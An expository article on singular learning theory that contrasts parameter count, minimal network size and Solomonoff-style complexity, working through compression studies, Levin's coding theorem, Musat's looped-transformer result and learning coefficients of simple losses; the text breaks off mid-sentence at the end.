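# Parameter count and effective complexity of neural networks in singular learning theory

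## Why counting parameters does not measure what a network has learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers until the function's outputs fit some data. Large language models, the networks that produce text, have billions of them. The parameter count is the usual measure of a network's size, but it does not measure how much the network has learned. In older statistics, there are good reasons to treat it as a measure of learning, because each extra parameter gives a model one more way to fit the data.

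Singular learning theory offers a replacement for the parameter count. It extends Bayesian statistics to models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed the theory with his students and collaborators. The founding paper appeared in 2001 and a book followed in 2009, with further work since. Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne began applying the theory to deep learning around 2020, as he recounts in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

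### Smaller copies of large networks

Engineers can shrink a trained network in several ways. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one.

Quantization is a problem for parameter counting because it reduces the number of bits used to store each weight without changing the number of weights. According to *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), the best current methods store a weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 with almost no loss in performance. At 2 bits, the standard methods, which round each weight separately, score about as well as random guessing. A method that replaces short groups of weights with entries from a learned codebook does much better. After a brief retraining of the codebook, the 2-bit version of Phi-4-mini, a 3.84-billion-weight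 model, scored 63.8 on a set of question-answering tests, against 71.0 at full precision. About an eighth of the bits was therefore enough for most of the score. The loss was much larger on tasks where the model has to write out reasoning or code, with 2-bit Phi-4-mini keeping only about half of its original accuracy.

Whether a network loses "next to nothing at 4 bits" also depends on what is rounded. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-bit format was lossless. When both the weights and the intermediate values of an 8-billion-weight Llama model were rounded to 4 bits, the model kept between 87 and 97 percent of its accuracy, depending on the method. However, *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) presents a method that limits each weight to three possible values (log₂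 3 ≈ 1.58 bits) and claims that the resulting models still handle complex reasoning.

Pruning gives similar results, but with a clearer limit. *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing up to a third of the layers of a 3-billion-weight model with only a minor drop in quality. But in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and retrained it. The pruned model kept nearly 90 percent of its score on tests where it only had to pick among given answers, but 63 percent where it had to generate the answer. Retraining every remaining weight on grade-school math problems brought it to 51.5 percent on such problems, compared with 79.3 percent for the original model. The deleted layers had therefore contributed to the original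 model's performance.

The most instructive result for present purposes comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, pruned a model of 80 billion parameters to 23 billion and retrained it by distillation. Its average over eight benchmarks went from 82.68 to 73.45. Then they took the same 23-billion architecture, started it from random weights, and gave it the same teacher and the same number of training tokens. It reached 61.66. Here are two networks with identical parameter counts and identical further training, twelve points apart. Evidently 23 billion parameters are enough for a score of 73, and evidently that does not make such a setting easy to find from a random start. (The comparison flatters pruning somewhat, since the pruned network inherits the work that went into training its parent, and the other one might have caught up with more data.)

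A successful compression therefore puts an upper bound on the smallest size the network could have had. A failed one proves little, since a better method might succeed. Neither result measures how much the network has learned, but together they are enough to discredit parameter count as the measure. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) cites pruning and distillation for this purpose and concludes that the information a trained network has captured is "in some sense decoupled from the number of parameters." This statement does not specify the sense in which the two are decoupled.

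### A network with three weights

A simple example is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It has three weights, w₁, w₂ and b, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. With the weights (1, 1, −1.5), it computes AND, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. It also computes AND with the weights (2, 2, −3). The weights can be set in infinitely many ways, but the unit can compute only 14 different functions of its inputs.

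In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the name "parameter-function map" for the map from each setting of the weights, θ, to the function f_θ that the network computes. Training changes the weights, but the resulting function is what matters afterwards, so much depends on which settings the map sends to the same function.

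A loss is a number that measures how badly a network does the task with a given setting of its parameters. For the unit above, the loss can be the number of errors. If the task is AND, the weights (1, 1, −0.5) get two of the four inputs wrong because they compute OR. For networks that output probabilities, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The training loss is the average over the examples at hand, and the population loss is the average over everything the source of the data could produce. Singular learning theory studies the shape of the population loss.

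Some loss may be unavoidable. Nobody can predict a fair coin with an average loss below 0.693. A model that gives heads a probability of 3/4 has an average loss of 0.837 on that coin, and the excess, 0.144, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the truth. In general, for true probabilities q and predicted probabilities p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. When a task allows a tolerance ε, it allows this much excess loss.

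The Bayesian part starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Suppose each of the unit's three weights is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The parameter-function map turns this into a prior over functions, in which each function's probability is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute it. For a unit this small, the probabilities are solid angles and can be calculated exactly. "Always 0" and "always 1" get 27.7 percent each, "copy x₁" gets 4.8 percent, OR gets 4.2 percent and AND gets 1.5 percent.

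Suppose we then observe that the inputs (0, 0) give 0 and the inputs (1, 1) give 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each function by the probability it assigned to these observations (here 1 or 0), then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Four functions fit both observations perfectly. Copy x₁ and copy x₂ each have a posterior probability of 31.5 percent, OR has 27.4 percent, and AND has 9.6 percent. OR is nearly three times as probable as AND only because nearly three times as many settings of the weights compute it.

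The same effect is enormous in a slightly larger network. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and 2,001 parameters. There are only 128 possible inputs, so the network has far more parameters than possible data points, and it can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) Boolean functions of those inputs. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed a simple curve. If that curve also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the most and least common functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. With ten billion draws, they could observe only about ten of those orders directly. Even a difference of ten orders would support the argument, because every one of these functions belongs to a network with the same 2,001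 parameters.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the prior while holding the architecture fixed. They trained a ten-layer network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The network did well on simple target functions when its initial weights were drawn from a narrow distribution, but significantly worse when the distribution was eight times as wide. It did poorly on very complex targets either way. The parameter count was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference on simple targets.

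### Short programs and random programs

The standard way to define "simple" in that result is Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. Each function in the seven-input example is a string of 128 answers. A program can produce the string for "always 0" with a loop that prints 0, which is much shorter than a list of the answers when the string is long. A string generated by coin tosses almost always has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another universal machine changes an object's complexity by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Mingard and colleagues substitute a measure based on a file-compression method.

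In the early 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff asked what happens if one draws the program at random. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and a particular 13-bit program is eight times rarer. The probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that produce it. Suppose only one 10-bit program and twelve 13-bit programs produce a given output. Its Kolmogorov complexity is 10 bits, the length of the shortest program. The total probability of the thirteen programs is 20/8192, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that, about 8.7 bits, is the output's Solomonoff-style complexity. It is lower than the Kolmogorov complexity because it also counts the longer programs, whose combined probability here is 12/8192, compared with 8/8192 for the shortest.

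To make a prediction, Solomonoff induction discards every program that contradicts the data so far and weights each remaining program's prediction by that program's original probability. A footnote in *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, an online discussion, describes this in Bayesian terms as conditioning a complexity prior over Turing machines (idealized computers) on the input–output pairs already seen. The three-weight unit example above followed the same steps, with settings of the weights in place of programs.

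### Three questions in place of one

The complexity of a network can therefore mean at least three things: the number of parameters it has, the smallest number that would have sufficed for the task (its minimal size), or a Solomonoff-style complexity, which is minus the logarithm of the fraction of all parameter settings that do the task. We can give all three for the unit with three weights, if a weight fixed at zero counts as a weight left out.

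| Function | Parameters in the unit | Fewest nonzero weights that suffice | Share of random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3 | 0 | 27.7% |
| Always 1 | 3 | 1 | 27.7% |
| Copy x₁ | 3 | 1 | 4.8% |
| OR | 3 | 2 | 4.2% |
| AND | 3 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Exactly one input is 1 | 3 | impossible | 0% |

The unit needs all three weights to compute AND. Without b, for example, it outputs 1 on (1, 1) only if w₁ + w₂ is positive. At least one of the two weights must then be positive, so the unit also outputs 1 when only that weight's input is on.

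The second column is constant, so it cannot distinguish the functions. The other two tend to move together, but only loosely. "Always 1" and "copy x₁" each need a single weight, yet their shares differ almost sixfold, while "always 0" and "always 1" have different minimal sizes but the same share. The shares also depend on the prior. Widening the distribution for b alone would put even more of the probability on the two constant functions. With a graded loss, the share also depends on the tolerance ε and shrinks as ε does. The learning coefficient, the central number in singular learning theory, describes how fast it shrinks.

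These questions are easy to confuse. If a network still works after heavy pruning, that is evidence about its minimal size, but not direct evidence that a large share of parameter settings would have worked. The two Qwen networks suggest that this difference matters in practice. They do not measure the share, because training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, differs from drawing weights at random.

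Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes on the mathematics of neural networks, suggests that in practical settings the size of the smallest network that learns a task might differ from a Solomonoff-like measure of the task's complexity, and that singular learning theory provides "a nice mathematical 'qualitative cartoon' for how the two notions of complexity decouple." He adds that the two are roughly the same in many simple cases.

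Vaintrob makes this remark informally and in passing, without proof, in a discussion that deliberately drops logarithmic factors. The remark also leaves three choices unspecified: the family of networks in which to look for the smallest, the distribution of the random weights, and how much error a network can make and still count as having learned the task. These choices change the answer, as even the three-weight unit shows. Once they are fixed, both quantities have exact definitions, and one can calculate and compare them for small enough networks.

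## The smallest program and the probability of a random one

Vaintrob defines his two measures on Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit consists of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Each gate takes its inputs from the input bits or from earlier gates, so the circuit has no loops. *The generalization phase diagram*, his first post on the subject, defines the size of a circuit as the number of operations it performs. The "hard" complexity of a task, N, is the size of the smallest circuit that does it. This is the minimal size from the previous section, with gates in place of weights. Vaintrob prefers circuits to Turing machines because he considers questions about Turing machines extremely complicated and dependent on one's model of logic. Circuit size also stays close to running time, since a circuit without loops needs a separate gate for every operation, whereas a very short program can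 run for a very long time.

The second measure comes from a random draw. Choose a size, pick one circuit of that size at random, and ask how likely it is to do the task. Some sizes give a better chance than others, and Vaintrob takes the best one. The Solomonoff complexity of the task is minus the logarithm of that best probability:

S = min over sizes N′ of −log₂ P(a random circuit of size N′ does the task).

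S cannot be much larger than N. At least one circuit of size N does the task, so a random circuit of size N does it with probability at least one divided by the number of circuits of that size. Take a task with ten input bits whose smallest circuit has 100 gates. Each gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits and takes its two inputs from at most 109 earlier wires. Choosing a gate therefore takes at most log₂ 16 + 2 log₂ 109 ≈ 17.5 bits, so choosing the whole circuit, and hence S, is at most 1,754 bits. The number of bits per gate grows only logarithmically with the size of the circuit, and Vaintrob leaves out logarithmic factors throughout, so in his units S is at most about N.

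In one later sentence he reverses this and writes that the hard complexity is a lower bound on the Solomonoff complexity. This looks like a slip, because he had derived a lower bound on the probability, and taking minus the logarithm turns that into an upper bound on the Solomonoff complexity. His example of a gap between the two measures also works only if S is the smaller one.

### Text that the machine ignores

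Vaintrob argues from padding that S does not depend heavily on the size of the programs drawn, even though the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit. Suppose a 10-bit program does the task on a machine that stops reading where the program ends. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, 1,024 begin with that program, and all of them do the task because the last 10 bits have no effect. That is one string in 1,024, the same share as among strings of 10 bits or 1,000 bits.

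Some machines need a marker before text they should ignore, as Python needs # before a comment. A 3-bit marker lowers the share of strings that perform the task to one in 8,192, but making the strings longer doesn't lower it further. Longer strings can also contain other programs for the same task, which raise the share, as the twelve 13-bit programs did in the previous section.

Vaintrob admits that building a comment into a circuit takes some thought. The extra gates come with random wiring, and if the output comes from the last gate, they can change it. Mathematicians have worked out what happens for a close relative of circuits, the and/or formula, in which ANDs and ORs join variables and negated variables in a tree. The size of a formula is its number of leaves, meaning the places where a variable appears. Kozik proved a theorem about very large random formulas on k variables, which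 Broutin and Mailler (2015), in *And/Or trees*, extended to many other kinds of random tree. As the formula grows, the probability that it computes a given function f approaches a limit of the order of

1 / k^(L(f)+1),

where L(f) is the smallest number of leaves with which a formula can compute f.

The function x₁, for example, needs one leaf, so its probability is of order 1/k². A huge formula can still compute x₁, because "x₁ or (x₁ and anything)" equals x₁ whatever replaces "anything". Two leaves have to be x₁, each with probability 1/(2k), and the rest of the tree is free. The second x₁ serves the same purpose as the # sign. Minus the logarithm of the limiting probability is (L(f) + 1) log₂ k plus a constant, so for these formulas the hard and the Solomonoff complexity agree up to a logarithmic factor.

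The result depends on the shape of the random tree. Kozik's theorem concerns trees drawn uniformly from all binary trees of a given size, which tend to have some leaves close to the root. In a random binary search tree, built by inserting random numbers one at a time, the nearest leaf gets further from the root as the tree grows. A large formula of this shape almost certainly computes one of the two constant functions, so padding fails. Vaintrob's definition still works, because it uses the best size and small trees can still compute other functions, but S could not be determined from large random trees of this kind.

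How size is counted matters less. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, counted every node of the tree instead of only the leaves, and allowed nodes with more than two branches. The function "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" takes four leaves and three connectives. Its probability is of order 1/k⁵ in Kozik's setting and 1/k⁷ in theirs, and in both the exponent grows with the minimal size.

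### Levin's coding theorem

For programs, a much sharper result exists. Leonid Levin published it in 1974, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) records, and Gregory Chaitin found it independently. It concerns prefix programs, a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another, so that no program needs a marker to show where it ends. Write m(x) for Solomonoff's probability that a random program prints x and halts:

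m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that print x.

Levin's coding theorem states that K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and m(x) is the total probability that a random program outputs x. The O(1) term is bounded by a constant that depends on the machine but not on x. The theorem covers any finite task, since one can write the task's table of answers as a string.

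The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so −log₂ m(x) is at most K(x). The reverse bound is surprising, as Péter Gács remarks in his *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), because an output might owe its high probability to many long programs. According to Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, the key step is that many long programs for the same output imply a short one. If k programs of length n print x, then some program of length n − log₂ k + O(1) also prints it.

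To see why, suppose that 1,024 programs of 20 bits print x. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so at most 1,024 outputs can have 1,024 programs each. We can run all the 20-bit programs side by side and list the outputs in the order they reach their 1,024th program. Stating x's position in this list takes 10 bits, and a short fixed routine can rebuild the list and print the output at that position. This new program for x is about 10 bits long plus a constant, where 10 = 20 − log₂ 1,024.

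This sketch still needs a few bits to state the numbers 20 and 1,024. The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) avoids this by treating all lengths together. It runs every program in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability found for each output. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of two, x receives a shorter codeword, and the last codeword has ⌈−log₂ m(x)⌉ + 1 bits. The codewords of x together use at most m(x) of the available space, and the values of m(x) over all outputs add up to at most 1, so the space never runs out. The output with probability 20/8192 in the previous section would end up with a 10-bit codeword.

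The exact agreement depends on the restriction to prefix programs that halt. Gács showed that it fails for machines that write their output bit by bit and never have to stop, though a slightly weaker bound holds, as Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*.

The proof also needs unlimited time, because decoding a codeword means running all programs in parallel for as long as it takes. The survey *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes the result one would want under a time limit: if an efficient algorithm produces a string of n bits with probability δ, then some efficient program of about log₂(1/δ) bits produces it too. Researchers can prove this, with an extra term of order log n, only under a strong unproven assumption about how far efficient algorithms can do without random bits. Without the assumption, they can prove narrower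 cases. According to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024), Levin proved such a theorem for distributions whose probabilities can be calculated efficiently, and later work covers every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, provided the decoding program may use random bits. A time limit therefore removes the guarantee that there is no gap, but doesn't prove that one exists.

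If the smallest size for a task is far from the size implied by the probability of doing it at random, one of the theorem's conditions must fail. Either time or memory is limited, or "size" means the size of a network rather than the length of a program.

### A short program that needs a lot of memory

Vaintrob gives one example where the two measures agree and one where they disagree. The first uses strings of ten letters from an alphabet of n letters, and a random list of prefixes that has one prefix of one letter, n of two letters, n² of three, and so on. The task is to output 1 if a string starts with a listed prefix and 0 otherwise. The prefixes of each length cover 1/n of all strings. With n = 100, a program that always outputs 0 is wrong on 10 percent of strings. A program that stores the one-letter prefix is wrong on 9 percent, and one that also stores the hundred two-letter prefixes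 is wrong on 8 percent.

The list is random, so it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Specifying one set of a hundred two-letter prefixes takes about 800 bits, so a random program encodes it with probability roughly 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, and a circuit must encode the same prefixes in its gates. The number of prefixes that must be stored depends on the tolerance, and both measures grow with that number, up to logarithmic factors.

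To show how the two measures could differ, he imagines an algorithm that has a short description but needs a lot of memory. The circuit in his example is in effect an instruction to run a certain program, using the rest of the circuit as working memory, followed by random text. Suppose the program has 1,000 bits and runs for a million steps on a million bits of memory. A circuit that lays out every step as a new layer needs about 10¹² gates. Cleverer layouts need fewer, but suppose the smallest circuit still has ten million. If S were about 1,000 bits, the two measures would differ by a factor of ten thousand.

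It is not clear that S would be anywhere near 1,000 bits, because the definition calls for a circuit whose gates are drawn at random. For such a circuit to run the program, part of it must carry out the instructions, and part must act as memory, holding each bit until an instruction changes it. Only very particular wiring acts as memory, and since a circuit has no loops, that wiring has to appear again for every step. The random draw has to produce this whole interpreter as well as the program's 1,000 bits, and the interpreter is the less likely of the two. There may be so many ways to wire an interpreter that the odds are much better than this suggests, but Vaintrob gives no argument for that.

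For formulas, the odds are provably not much better. Broutin and Mailler report two bounds by Lefmann and Savický, later improved, that hold for every function f of k variables. If L(f) is the number of leaves in the smallest formula for f, then minus the natural log of the probability that a very large random formula computes f lies between c₂L(f)/k² and c₁L(f) ln k, for positive constants c₁ and c₂. A task with 100 input bits whose smallest formula has 10¹⁵ leaves therefore has a complexity in the second sense of at least c₂ × 10¹¹, even if a 1,000-bit program performs the same task. These bounds do not settle the question for circuits, because a circuit, unlike a formula, can reuse the result of a gate.

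The example does work if we fix one large universal circuit, which already contains the interpreter and the memory, and draw only the bits in its program slots. The 1,000-bit program then comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, with the remaining slots treated as padding. So the argument seems to need a fixed universal circuit that reads the program as data. But then the comparison mixes two families, because N counts the gates of circuits with any wiring, while S measures random settings of a single circuit. Within that single circuit, the natural measure of size is the length of the program in the slots, which again agrees with S, apart from any effects of the limits on time and memory.

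A neural network of fixed architecture resembles the universal circuit in that its weights are slots in a fixed arrangement. But an ordinary feedforward network, which passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, has no built-in interpreter, so its weights have to supply the interpreter as well as the program.

### Looped networks and Musat's theorem

A network that can reuse its weights needs few of them to implement an interpreter. For networks of this kind, Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that size and program length agree up to a logarithm. The network is a looped version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It applies one block of layers repeatedly and adds one position of working memory after each pass. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies within fixed limits.

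The theorem concerns the weight norm, here the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values, ‖θ‖ₚᵖ. With p = 2 this is the quantity that the common training method called weight decay pushes down. For a function f from strings to strings, the smallest norm of a network that computes it satisfies

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. In effect the left side counts the non-zero weights. None of them can be smaller than δ, and in the networks that Musat constructs nearly all of them equal δ exactly.

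One half of the proof turns a network into a program. In a network with s non-zero weights, neurons whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, so one can delete them, leaving at most about s neurons of each kind. A list of the non-zero weights then describes the whole network. Each entry needs about log₂ s bits for the weight's position and a constant number of bits for its value. The list and a fixed routine that simulates transformers together form a program of s log₂ s + O(s) bits. A network with a million non-zero weights becomes a program of about 20 million bits, plus a few million more.

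The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. Musat takes a large square matrix whose entries are all either 0 or δ and chooses which are non-zero so that the pattern encodes the program. There are so many possible patterns that each non-zero weight can carry close to log₂ n bits of an n-bit program. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads one entry per pass and writes the program into working memory. A second set of weights, which simulates a universal Turing machine, then runs it. This second set is the same for every program, whatever its length or running time, and so provides the fixed interpreter that Vaintrob's random circuit lacked.

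The full logarithmic saving appears only for very long programs. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, the formula gives about 52,000 non-zero weights, but the recipe in the proof uses about 387,000 for the stored pattern. A tighter count reduces this to about 150,000 in a matrix of the same size, still three times the formula's figure. Even for a trillion-bit program, the recipe uses twice as many weights as the formula gives. The network also needs almost seven million passes to read the million-bit program before it can start to run it, and the norm does not measure this extra computation.

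The second half of the proof needs loops to keep the number of weights small. A feedforward network has separate weights for each layer, so a longer computation generally takes more of them, and the number of weights starts to reflect running time, as circuit size does. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot consistent with this: in residual networks without loops, the smallest weight norm tracks the size of the smallest Boolean circuit. The first half of the proof does not need loops, because a feedforward network with s non-zero weights of fixed precision is also a program of about s log₂ s bits. The shortest program is therefore never much longer than the description of the smallest feedforward network, though that network can be very large even when the program is very short.

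The first half requires fixed precision. If weights could be arbitrary real numbers, a single weight could hold the full text of *Hamlet* in its digits, as Vaintrob points out, and we could not infer program length from the number of weights. Musat proves the equivalence both when f is a single output string and when f is any function that a program can compute on every input. In both cases the network's output must be exactly right.

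So for long programs, the smallest looped network gives the length of the shortest program, and by Levin's theorem that length also gives the probability of a random program. Musat found reasons to doubt that it gives the probability of random weights too. Suppose one draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network does nothing, because an output requires some neuron with non-zero weights both coming in and leading to the output. With an average of 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion, at most 0.2 percent of the networks ever produce an output or halt.

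Assigning each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm doesn't work either. There are up to about 2ⁿ functions with programs of around n bits, while the norm grows only like n/log₂ n, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Mingard and colleagues did find that random weights favor simple functions in networks without loops. Musat leaves open whether a looped network with ever more non-zero weights could still give a sensible distribution over functions.

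## Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

Musat's difficulty arises because the network keeps growing. If the number of weights stays fixed, the share of random weight settings that do the task to within a tolerance ε is well defined. The learning coefficient measures how fast this share shrinks as ε decreases. That rate depends on the shape of the loss around its minima.

### Regular and singular models

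One simple network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so it predicts y = abx. The data scatter around this prediction with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) both predict 6x, so they fit any data equally well.

The Fisher information matrix makes this redundancy visible. It records how strongly small changes in the parameters change the probabilities that the model gives to the data. Its entry for parameters i and j is

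I_ij(w) = E[ (∂ log p / ∂w_i) (∂ log p / ∂w_j) ],

where p is the probability of a data point under the setting w and E is the average over data points. For y = abx the matrix has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 at every setting, so it has no inverse. The reason is that raising a by a small percentage and lowering b by the same percentage leaves the product unchanged to first order. With a single weight, y = ax, the matrix is just the number 1.

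A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. According to Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, almost all models that extract hidden structure are singular, including neural networks, mixture models, matrix factorizations and hidden Markov models. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, are an extreme case. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is not invertible at any nontrivial parameter setting.

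K(w) is the population loss at w minus its lowest value. At a setting that matches the truth exactly, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of its second derivatives. If the Hessian is invertible at a minimum, K rises quadratically in every direction, and the settings within tolerance form a small ellipsoid. At a degenerate minimum, K rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, in at least one direction. If the data in the two-weight example are pure noise, the best prediction is always 0 and K = a²b²/2. The minima are then all the settings with a = 0 or b = 0, which form a cross, and every point on it is degenerate.

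### Four losses on a square

Suppose we draw two weights, w₁ and w₂, uniformly between −1 and 1, and let V(ε) be the fraction of the square where K ≤ ε. The losses below do not depend on the signs of the weights, so we can calculate as if both weights were between 0 and 1.

For K = w₁² + w₂², the settings within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε. The disc has area πε and the whole square has area 4, so V = πε/4.

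For K = w₁², the weight w₂ has no effect. The condition is |w₁| ≤ √ε, which gives V = √ε.

For K = w₁²w₂², the loss of the two-weight network apart from a factor of 2, the condition is w₁w₂ ≤ √ε. When w₂ is below √ε, every w₁ satisfies it. When w₂ is larger, w₁ can go up to √ε/w₂. Adding the two parts gives

V = √ε + ∫ (√ε / w₂) dw₂ = √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

with the integral running from √ε to 1.

The loss K = w₁²w₂⁴ also arises in a very small network. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers a single unit that multiplies its input by a, raises the result to the power r, and multiplies that by b. With r = 2 and a target of zero, the excess loss is proportional to b²a⁴, which is K with w₁ = b and w₂ = a. The condition K ≤ ε now becomes w₁w₂² ≤ √ε. Every w₁ satisfies it when w₂ is below ε^(1/4), and above that w₁ can go up to √ε/w₂². The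 total volume is V = 2ε^(1/4) − √ε.

| Loss K | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 19% | 2.0% | 1/4 | 1 |

All four have two parameters, but at the smaller tolerance a random setting is about 2.5 million times as likely to succeed with w₁²w₂⁴ as with w₁² + w₂².

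The last two columns come from a law that Watanabe proved for a very wide class of losses:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the parameter count d, and c is a positive constant. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the share by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve the error, as Lau and colleagues put it.

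The logarithm for w₁²w₂² comes from the arms of the cross. Every tenfold range of w₂ between √ε and 1 contributes the same area, and the number of such ranges grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 10⁻⁸ this makes the share ten times as large as for w₁² alone, although both have λ = 1/2. The logarithm also distorts estimates of the exponent, because the slope of log V against log ε at that tolerance is 0.45 instead of 1/2.

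The choice of prior affects λ less than it affects the shares. Replacing one smooth prior with another changes c but not λ or m, as long as both are positive at the minima. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians sometimes use, vanishes at the singularities. According to Watanabe, it makes λ at least d/2 even in a singular model. The low values in the table therefore require a prior that gives some weight to the degenerate settings.

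### What resolution of singularities contributes

The integrals above were easy because three of the four losses are single products of powers. The loss of a real network is nothing like that. The proof of the volume law rests on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, the resolution of singularities. It applies to any analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series near every point. There is always a change of coordinates w = g(u), possibly a different one in each of finitely many patches, after which the loss is a single product,

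K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

and the volume element is |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| du times a positive function. The k's and h's are whole numbers.

The sum w₁² + w₂² illustrates this. In the part of the square where |w₂| ≤ |w₁|, we set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, with v between −1 and 1. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the area element becomes |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² stays between 1 and 2, so it can change c but not the exponent. Without that factor, we integrate |u| over |u| ≤ √ε, which gives a multiple of ε, so λ = 1. The rest of the square works the same way with w₁ and w₂ exchanged.

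In general, integrating u^h over the region where u^(2k) ≤ ε gives a multiple of ε^((h+1)/(2k)). Each coordinate in each patch thus has an exponent (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these, because the volume that shrinks most slowly dominates the total as ε goes to 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch whose exponent equals λ. Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is rational.

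Watanabe combines the coordinates rigorously using the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior. For w₁²w₂² it equals 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴ it equals 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), whose pole nearest zero is at −1/4, so λ = 1/4. A standard integral transform then recovers the volume law from the poles. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) credits Watanabe with first connecting these geometric quantities with statistical learning.

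It follows that when two losses have separate parameters, the learning coefficient of their sum is the sum of their learning coefficients, and that of their product is the smaller of the two. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) resolves a three-parameter neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ in four patches and finds λ = 3/4. The rules give this value more quickly. Replacing c by c′ = ab + c preserves volume and turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

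### Idle directions and slow directions

The learning coefficient can fall below d/2 because some directions do nothing. With K = w₁², we could delete w₂ and obtain a regular model with one parameter and the same λ. Murfet and colleagues use the name "minimally singular" for losses that look like this near every minimum, after a suitable change of coordinates:

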